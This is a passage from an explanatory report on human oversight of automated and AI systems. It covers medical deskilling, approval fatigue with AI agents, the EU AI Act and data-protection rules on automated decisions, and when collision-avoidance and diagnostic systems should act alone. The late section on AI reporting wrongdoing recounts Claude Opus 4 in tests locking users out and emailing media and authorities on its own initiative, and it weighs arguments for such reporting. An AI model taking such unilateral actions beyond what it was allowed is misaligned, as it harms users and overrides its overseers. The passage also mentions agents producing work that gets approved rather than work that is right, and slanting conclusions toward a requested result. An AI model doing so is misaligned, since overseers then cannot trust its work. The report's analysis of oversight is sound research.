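| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after using AI. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps, five found more and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but allows a smaller one.

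Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital that uses AI every day and needs its doctors to cope when the software fails. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

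Other studies of colonoscopy are more reassuring, but their evidence is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors were gaining experience over those years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later examinations, but it compared only six doctors.

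People who use AI can also end up never learning a skill. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, compared with 67% for those without it, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow’s expertise while boosting today’s productivity*. The AI group finished only slightly faster. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what they would know a year later, but a company that expects its junior engineers to review agents' code one day has reason to worry about the gap.

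### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies design agents makes human oversight worse. Users have to pursue their own goals and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and the interface presents them in a form that suits the agent's process more than the user's needs. Users start approving things out of habit and eventually lose the practice they need to judge them.

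Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to evaluate or train their systems. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, which will encourage even less careful review. An agent could end up producing work that gets approved instead of work that is right, without any developer intending it.

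The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the claim about attention. The claim that supervising AI erodes skill over time has weaker support, since the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports of mental decline and on early brain measurements of people who wrote essays with a language model. They present the feedback loop as a risk but do not measure it.

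They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. This difference shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people can't do it. The developers who set limits in advance had already begun to adapt, although some of their other habits were riskier.

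Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, take turns reviewing, and not oversee output they benefit from. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less and less time on each decision while their approval rate stays the same. They concede that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that any such measure can be gamed. They do not test these remedies in the paper.

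### Checking results instead of steps

A reviewer can save attention by checking only the agent's finished work instead of every step it took. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to complete a task. Spending ten seconds on each would take 33 minutes, and a reviewer no better than Anthropic's testers would still miss more than eight in ten dangerous actions. The same 33 minutes might be enough to test the finished work properly. This approach is most attractive when the result is much easier to check than to produce, as with a route through a maze, and when mistakes are easy to undo.

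Mitchell and colleagues object that reviewing outputs misses some errors, and that agents can do damage before there is any output to review. If an agent deletes a customer database or sends private files to a stranger, a perfect final report doesn't help. Someone has to restrict or approve those actions beforehand, even if nobody reviews the agent's other actions.

Tests of the result may also cover less than the reviewer assumes. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The same paper cites research on code repairs that passed their tests but did not work.

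Even a complete check for errors would not have revealed the agent's influence on the farm analysis, because every option was defensible. Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar problem when they told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis. The share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates stayed essentially the same. A reviewer who recalculated every estimate would have found nothing wrong. The reviewer would have needed to know what rule the agent was supposed to use to draw a conclusion from its estimates, and whether it had followed that rule.

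So some steps still need a person's attention, but far fewer than 200. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, reports, for example, that a person who delegates data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. In the farm analysis, the agent could have listed the four choices before it started, giving both options for each and recommending neither. An analyst could have read that list in a couple of minutes and asked the board which kind of productivity it cared about.

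## What do laws require of the human decision-maker, and can people meet the requirement?

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to have people oversee it, in addition to meeting the Act's other duties. European data protection law, its British counterpart and California's privacy rules have provisions on automated decisions that apply only if no person takes a real part, so an organisation can often avoid them by adding a reviewer. Under all these laws, a lot depends on what the reviewer can do.

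### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and the courts, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. In the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
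- stay aware of their own possible automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system has its own duty to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital can't meet this duty by buying well-designed software and asking an overworked radiologist to oversee it.

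Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. In July 2026, the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, courts and other uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
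| Systems for public authorities that were in use before those dates | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems that were in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |

A private clinic that buys haemorrhage software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. The July regulation also loosened a duty that was already in force. Organisations must still help their staff understand AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

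Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. If each person would accept 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9%. If they both mistake the same lookalikes for the person sought, they could both accept as many as 30%. In Skitka's flight simulation, pairs made about as many errors as individuals, but they worked together, so the result may not hold for people who check separately.

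### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

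The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole for organisations that have software produce a score and a person make the formal decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly closed it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

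The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank generally would not know how the score worked.

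As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling relies on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. The Court set no percentage above which a score becomes a decision, and a percentage would be a poor guide to how carefully people review the scores. Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of 100 applicants with poor scores. At one bank, loan officers read every file and find good reasons to lend to two people. At the other, nobody opens the files, and two people get loans through a clerical error. Although only the first bank has people reviewing applications, the score strongly affects the outcome at both, so it's reasonable for applicants to either bank to be able to find out how it works.

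### What counts as taking part

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* says the new rules make it easier to use fully automated decisions, with safeguards instead of a general ban. The rules also define the human role more directly, treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

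The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained this test in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should review the decision while it can still be changed, and have the authority to change it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind its output. In one of the ICO's examples, a manager looks at an employee's clocking-in records before deciding whether to issue a warning for lateness. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, and neither does checking an occasional case, because no human would have decided the unchecked cases.

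If a company receives 10,000 job applications and a recruiter spends five minutes on each, the review takes 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers and found that many relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Checking a well-chosen sample properly might improve the company's decisions more than glancing at every application, but it would not give each applicant the human decision that the UK test is about.

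California has similar privacy rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

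A separate California law, Senate Bill 1120, has barred health insurers since January 2025 from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is necessary, and they must consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. The law sets no minimum time for each case, so it does not guarantee a careful review.

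### Being present and being effective

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present. A regulator can't see that ability in the system's everyday output, only that somebody was given the job and attended a course. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers this a poor substitute. For each duty in Article 14, an organisation can produce documents that look reassuring, but the experimental results are much less reassuring.

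| Duty | What an organisation can show | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Notice malfunctions | A manual and training records | Only six of 48 doctors and students mentioned unprompted that an AI had become less reliable, though its accuracy fell from 90% to zero |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Course certificates | Planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points despite a 20-hour course |
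| Interpret the output | A guide to the scores | Radiologists treated an AI's prediction as independent evidence when it came from the same X-ray |
| Override the output | A button and written permission | Nine in ten bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it |
| Stop the system | A stop button | Testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands from a coding agent |

Despite these results, the duties may still be possible to meet. The call screeners in Allegheny County caught miscalculated scores because they could see the family's real records. The duty to stay aware of automation bias looks the least useful, since people can know about a bias and still be affected by it. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false alarm knew that one message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

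Regulators could also ask for better evidence than paperwork. An organisation can mix known errors with correct outputs, then count how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reject. If they catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. That range is narrow enough to tell useful review from a formality, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. None of the provisions described here explicitly requires such a test.

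### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz and colleagues (2024), sets out four conditions that overseers must meet to be effective:

- **Causal power.** They can change what the system does or what happens as a result.
- **Access to relevant knowledge.** They can find out enough about the system and the case to judge the output.
- **Self-control.** They are able to decide for themselves and act on their decision, which exhaustion or pressure may prevent.
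- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risks that they are there to reduce.

A reviewer can have formal authority and still not meet the other requirements. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a Polish example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the algorithm.

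The algorithm might put a woman in a category with little support because she has a good education and a long work history. She might then tell her adviser that she has just started caring for a sick parent and can work only in the mornings. The adviser has the power to change her category, but managers at some job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides, and there were no clear guidelines on when to make them. The system's display also made it hard to judge whether a category suited a particular person. Advisers had excessive workloads, so this one may intend to look into the case properly and never get round to it.

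The adviser probably wants to help her. The managers, however, feared that overrides would attract scrutiny from higher authorities. More training would have helped advisers understand the categories, but it would not have given them more time or changed what their managers wanted.

Laws cover these four conditions unevenly. The AI Act deals with power and knowledge in some detail, and the "support" required by Article 26 could include enough time to think. None of the provisions deals directly with the reviewer's intentions, which can matter a great deal. The EDPS paper describes experiments in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied hiring and lending decisions by 1,400 professionals. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A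 reviewer with those priorities could be competent, well trained and fully authorised, and still approve unfair decisions.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they generally rely on people for tasks that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The promise of oversight then makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. It also moves responsibility from the agencies that choose the algorithms and the companies that build them to the staff who use them.

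Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review this justification before the agency could go ahead. The burden would fall on the institution instead of on a caseworker who has to catch the errors later.

The evidence that people are poor overseers is strong in several fields, but it doesn't show that people can't oversee algorithms well. In the Colorado trial, children had fewer injuries when social workers could see a risk score, and the workers probably did better than the score would have done alone. This strengthens the case for Green's proposal, because if oversight works in some places and fails in others, an agency needs to test its own. It's harder to know whether oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad algorithms, because some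 governments might have adopted them anyway, with no reviewer.

The proposal also has a drawback. If caseworkers make many mistakes without an algorithm, a long approval process prolongs those mistakes. A fair test would therefore compare the decisions people make with the algorithm with the decisions made now, not with perfect decisions.

The EDPS paper views oversight more favourably, as one of several safeguards. A reviewer who catches 30% of harmful errors would be a terrible sole defence but might usefully add to testing and appeals. The danger is that developers test less thoroughly because they expect a person to catch what they miss. In an invented example, a system would cause 100 harmful errors a year without safeguards. Thorough testing removes 50 of them and lax testing removes 20, the reviewer catches 30% of the rest, and appeals correct half of what remains.

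| Harmful errors remaining | Thorough testing, no reviewer | Thorough testing and a reviewer | Lax testing and a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After testing | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| After review | 50 | 35 | 56 |
| After appeals | 25 | 17.5 | 28 |

The reviewer prevents a good deal of harm if testing stays thorough. But if having a reviewer leads to lax testing, the result is slightly worse than having no reviewer. The real figures could be less favourable, because the example ignores correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and the errors that survive testing may be the hardest for a person to spot.

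The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Organisations would then have no reason to accept a less reliable system just because a person signs off the results.

The paper also recommends outside audits of the reviewers. An audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate is a reason to look more closely at whether they were right to follow them. The paper's other safeguards include a second reviewer who doesn't see the first one's decision, limited terms for auditors, and publishing the results when an organisation tests its reviewers.

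### Who takes the blame

A person who can't prevent a system's mistakes may still take the blame for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

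It is sometimes fair to blame the operator. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. According to the EDPS paper, US accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. She neglected a real duty, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

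In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, reviewers could correct single cases but not the method. The government compared the income that people on welfare had reported with their tax records, and sent them debt notices when the two didn't match. It often calculated the debt by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the months when they correctly reported earning nothing.

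Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS paper concludes that, in theory, they had the power and understanding to override wrong ones, but that management targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Many staff processed notices without a proper review. A conscientious employee might have asked for payslips and cancelled a debt, but could not have changed the averaging method or the targets. An employee who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, because A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000.

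In 2023, a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) extended the blame in this case beyond the staff, strongly criticising ministers and senior officials. The EDPS paper recommends looking beyond individual staff in smaller failures too. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the controller failed to act, but also why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures were good enough.

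Excusing reviewers from all responsibility would be a mistake too, since students in a flight simulator made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy. The four conditions suggest that an adviser who had the time, knowledge and freedom to correct a category but didn't bother deserves some of the blame, and that if a manager had banned overrides, the manager deserves it instead.

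## When should a system that detects a problem be allowed to act on it?

Laws that require human review assume a person has time for it. A driver about to hit the car in front may have only a second or two. Most new cars therefore give a warning and then brake if the driver doesn't respond. Some older cars only gave the warning, so researchers can compare the two designs.

### Warning the driver or braking the car

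*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states for cars with and without these systems.

| System | Hitting the car in front | Hitting it and causing injuries | Being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −20% | −13% |
| Braking at low speeds, no warning | −43% | −45% | −12% |
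| Warning, then braking at higher speeds too | −50% | −56% | +20% |

Out of 100 crashes in which a car with no warning or braking system hits the car in front, a warning would prevent 27. Adding automatic braking would prevent another 23, or about a third of the remaining 73.

However, cars that braked automatically at higher speeds were hit from behind more often. If a car without any system is as likely to be hit from behind as to hit the car in front, 200 crashes of both kinds combined would fall to 160 with the warning alone and to 170 with warning and braking. By that count the warning alone did slightly better, although braking did far more to prevent injuries when a car hit the one in front. The problem should shrink as more of the cars behind brake automatically too.

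A larger 2022 study by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, found that warnings alone cut these crashes by 16%, and warnings with braking by 49%, according to the Taipei Times (2022). PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) has the newest figures: cars with automatic braking had 49.1% fewer of these crashes, and 41.8% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. There is no new estimate for warnings alone, because few recent cars have only a warning.

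PARTS estimates the cars' exposure to traffic from how often other cars hit them from behind, assuming that automatic braking doesn't affect this. If braking made these crashes 20% more common, as in Cicchino's data, the true reduction would be about 39%. Cicchino's own estimate of 50% doesn't depend on this assumption.

Allowing a system to act doesn't always help much. In the same PARTS data, lane-departure warnings had no significant effect on how often cars ran off the road (a 2% reduction, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to 4.7), and adding steering assistance raised the reduction only to about 5%. One reason may be that drivers switch these systems off. Mueller reports in *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), that automatic braking was on in 93% of cars seen at dealerships in 2023, while lane warnings were on in 57% of cars that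 had only the warning.

Results for heavy trucks seem to contradict those for cars. According to IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020), trucks with only a warning had 22% fewer crashes of all kinds than trucks with neither system, while trucks with automatic braking had 12% fewer. But for rear-end crashes, the kind these systems are meant to prevent, the reductions were almost the same, at 44% and 41%. Most of the ten-point gap must therefore come from other crashes, which suggests that the two groups of trucks had different drivers, routes or loads. All the trucks came from the same 62 carriers, but nobody assigned the systems at random.

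It is still unclear why the results for rear-end crashes were similar. IIHS suggests that truck drivers differ from car drivers, or that the carriers' systems varied. The data also came from a video-based safety programme, so these drivers may have taken warnings more seriously than most motorists do, and automatic braking adds little if drivers nearly always respond in time.

From September 2029, nearly all new cars in the US must both warn and brake, though the regulator wants to postpone this to 2031.

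### Waiting until the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness or their sense of direction. The US Air Force first tried warnings, which failed for three reasons, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015): false alarms made pilots distrust the warnings, an unconscious pilot can't respond, and a conscious one may misunderstand the warning or make the wrong manoeuvre.

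The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of the aircraft, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Its designers ranked three rules in this order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision comes last because pilots can switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

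To find out what would annoy pilots, the designers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they felt they had to. An automatic recovery that started later than this would not seem premature to them. The time between that point and the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground is the "nuisance budget", and the system has to act within it. Waiting this long makes false alarms rare, because a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so. It also means the system takes over only when a person could hardly still act in time.

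Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots since late 2014. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers warn, however, that pilots who expect it to save them may fly more recklessly. That would reduce the system's benefit, but a count of rescued pilots wouldn't show it.

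### Two pilots, two instructions

Passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS that detects a possible collision and tells the crew to climb or descend, but usually leaves the manoeuvre to them. It coordinates instructions between the two aircraft, so that if it tells one to descend, it tells the other to climb. This works only if neither crew does the opposite of what it is told.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in Germany. According to the German accident investigators (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), the cargo plane's onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to descend, and the crew followed it. The Russian crew's TCAS instruction was to climb, but an air traffic controller in Zurich had told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The planes collided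 36 seconds after the cargo crew received their instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

The investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so it would be unfair to say simply that the Russian crew should have trusted the machine. According to DW, Russian officials maintained after the accident that their pilots were supposed to weigh both instructions and decide for themselves. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the UN's aviation agency changed its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS priority over the controller.

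Despite a clear rule, pilots haven't followed the system reliably. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 instructions in European airspace. According to FlightGlobal, after eight seconds pilots had responded correctly to only 38% of first instructions, and in 33% of cases the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction.

Eight seconds is a strict limit for judging whether a crew has complied. The standard allows five seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. Some crews who seemed not to be following the instruction may have been flying aircraft that had not yet reversed their climb or descent. Michalski and Drozdowski later added a method that allows for this, and Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* puts correct responses in their study at 58.7%.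 Even so, aircraft whose crews followed the instruction passed each other at a greater vertical distance.

The next step is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. In modelling by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, automatic responses made flying significantly safer if they began within four seconds.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

Some medical systems already decide without a clinician. In 2018 the US regulator authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for retinopathy, damage that can lead to blindness. A family doctor's staff take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) found that the software detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and correctly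 cleared 90.7% of those without it.

If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would find 87 of them and refer 84 healthy people. Those 84 would have an unnecessary eye examination, and the 13 it missed might wait a year. A specialist might find nearly all 100 if every patient turned up, but only about 50 if half of them never made the appointment.

The software determines which patients see a specialist, who still decides on treatment. ChestLink, which received European approval in 2022, is similarly limited. It reports by itself only on chest X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence, and radiologists report on the rest.

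Rajpurkar and Topol (2025), in *Beyond Assistance*, propose extending this idea to much more of radiology. They argue that doctors are often bad at combining an AI's findings with their own judgement, so the doctor and the AI should do separate work. In one version, the AI gathers the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan. In another, the radiologist reads first and the AI drafts the report. In a third, some cases go to the AI alone, some to the radiologist alone, and some to both.

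The third version is the most controversial. We saw earlier that giving easy cases to an AI and hard ones to a person can beat either alone, but only if the hospital can tell which cases are hard. A radiologist who never sees ordinary scans may lose the sense of what normal looks like, and trainees learn on the cases the AI would take. The hospital also needs a way to find the AI's mistakes, such as having radiologists re-read a random 5% of the scans it clears. If the AI clears 100,000 scans a year and misses something in 0.1% of them, the radiologists would expect to find about five misses a year. If the rate rose to 0.5%, they would find about 25, enough to reveal a problem, though perhaps only after several months.

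### An AI that finds apparent wrongdoing

An AI agent working through a company's files may find what looks like fraud. If it tells only its user, it may be warning the person who committed the fraud, but telling the police or a journalist may expose an innocent person.

In tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the media and the authorities, according to safety documentation Anthropic published in May 2025. It did so in scenarios that involved serious wrongdoing, where it had tools that allowed such actions and had been told to take initiative.

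Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, told the model to basically rule out reporting to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now, because Claude's judgement wasn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society had no arrangements for such reports. Claude could still raise concerns, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority had opened to it. Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean falling short of what an exemplary human professional would do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred its models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

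These rules apply only to the model, so its developer may still report someone. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examine conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and that it may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police.

The case for letting an AI report wrongdoing is that some harms are too serious to leave the response to the person causing them. If a company is hiding deaths in a drug trial, an AI that only declines to help leaves patients in danger, and the company can use other software to keep hiding them. An accountant or nurse who kept quiet would deserve blame, and in some cases would be breaking the law. As AI agents take over the work of such employees, fewer people may also be left to notice wrongdoing and report it.

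An AI that reports suspected wrongdoing could easily make more false accusations than true ones. Suppose it handles 100 million tasks a month, of which one in 10,000 involves serious wrongdoing. If it detects 90% of these cases and wrongly reports 0.1% of the other tasks, it will make 9,000 correct reports and almost 100,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its reports will be correct.

An agent also sees only part of the situation. It can't call a colleague to ask whether a strange payment has an innocent explanation, and someone could plant forged files to make it accuse a rival. People who fear that their software may report them will keep information from it, including people who want advice on fixing a mistake. In a country where dissent is a crime, an AI that reports crimes to the authorities would report dissidents.

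Requiring much stronger evidence would reduce false reports, but nobody can choose the right threshold without knowing how often the AI is wrong in real cases. For now, a reporting channel inside the organisation that reaches someone other than the user looks better than silence or an email to the police. The channel fails if the people running it are involved in the problem, and the argument for outside reporting is strongest in that case.

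### When acting beats asking

All these cases involve the same trade-off. Let p be the share of a system's alarms that are true. If the system only warns, a person acts in time on a share q of the true alarms and a share r of the false ones. Let B be the harm that acting on a true alarm prevents, and L the harm that acting on a false one causes. The average benefit per alarm is:

system acts: pB − (1 − p)L

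person decides: pqB − (1 − p)rL

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the system should act if:

p(1 − q)B > (1 − p)(1 − r)L

The left side is the harm from real problems when a person would ignore the alarm or respond too late. The right side is the harm from acting on false alarms that a person would have stopped. The three examples below use invented figures.

| Action | p | q | r | B | L | Left side | Right side |
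|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking a car | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 30 | 0.45 |
| Giving a drug that can cause bleeding | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Reporting a user to the police | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 5 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The system should brake the car, but it shouldn't give the drug or report the user. In the drug example, doctors act equally often on true and false alarms, so their review doesn't help separate the two. The inequality then reduces to pB > (1 − p)L, which also fails, so neither a person nor a machine should give that drug based on the alarm alone.

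The inequality favours automatic action when there is too little time for even an attentive person to respond, because q is then low. It also favours automatic action that is narrow and easy to reverse, because L is then small and false alarms matter less. Someone must also have measured p, q and r in real use, or no one can tell whether the inequality favours automatic action. People must also broadly agree on the values of B and L. Drivers agree that a sudden stop is better than a crash, but citizens disagree about how many innocent people a city may detain to prevent one crime.

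### Objections to letting machines act

Even a system with good average accuracy can start making the same mistake everywhere it is used. Suppose 500 hospitals each use the same software on 200 scans a day, and an update makes it miss something in one scan in 100. That adds 1,000 errors a day, or 30,000 if nobody notices for a month. A doctor who read 200 scans a day and developed an equally bad habit would add two errors a day, and colleagues with different habits might notice. Developers can correct the software everywhere at once, but only after somebody discovers the fault, and letting the software act automatically removes many of the people who might discover it.

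Automatic action can also take away the chance to object before a decision takes effect. A patient can ask a doctor why a scan looked normal and mention a symptom the doctor had overlooked. But when a system stops a family's benefits overnight, they may go hungry while they appeal, even if they win. Legal limits on automated decisions are meant to address this problem, but a right to contest a decision afterwards does little to help if the harm is immediate and permanent.

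It may also be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. The hospital can blame the developer, and the developer can cite the regulator's approval or blame the way the hospital used the software. The maker of IDx-DR has accepted responsibility for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance, so an injured patient has someone to sue. But money may not satisfy a person who thinks a human being should have made the decision and been able to defend it.

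The most fundamental objection is that the inequality assumes somebody has already settled what counts as harm, a question that more accurate predictions wouldn't resolve. Part of a judge's job in sentencing a 19-year-old is deciding how much mercy youth deserves. A system that acts automatically must have that decision built in, and whoever sets B and L makes it for everyone, often without the public knowing.

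These objections are strong against automatic detention but weak against automatic braking in a car, because nobody disputes the purpose of braking and the driver regains control within seconds. In cases between these two, much depends on whether the system can take a smaller step first.

### Between warning and acting

A system allowed to **act unless vetoed** announces what it will do, waits, and goes ahead if nobody stops it. Some smartwatches, for example, call the emergency services after a hard fall if the wearer doesn't move or respond for about a minute. This works well when silence is a sign of trouble. It works less well with a busy radiologist, since silence may only mean that nobody has looked at the screen. A hospital should therefore record how often people use the veto and how often they should have used it.

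A veto is also less useful if the person must watch for hours in case they need it. Mueller reports that IIHS found no additional crash reduction from systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, compared with ordinary crash-avoidance features. Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same cities. The vehicles differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of supervision, but the results give no reason to assume that adding a supervisor makes a car safer than one built to drive alone.

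A system can be allowed to act before a person reviews its decision if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. For example, a bank can block a suspicious card payment and message the customer, who can release the payment with one reply. The block holds the payment until the customer, who knows most about it, can check it. Someone still has to review the blocks as a group, because each block may look reasonable even if the system keeps stopping one community's payments.

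**The alarm can go to a second person if the first doesn't respond.** If each person independently responds in time in 80% of cases, at least one will do so in 96%. The benefit is smaller when the second person has less time to respond, or when the same emergency occupies both.

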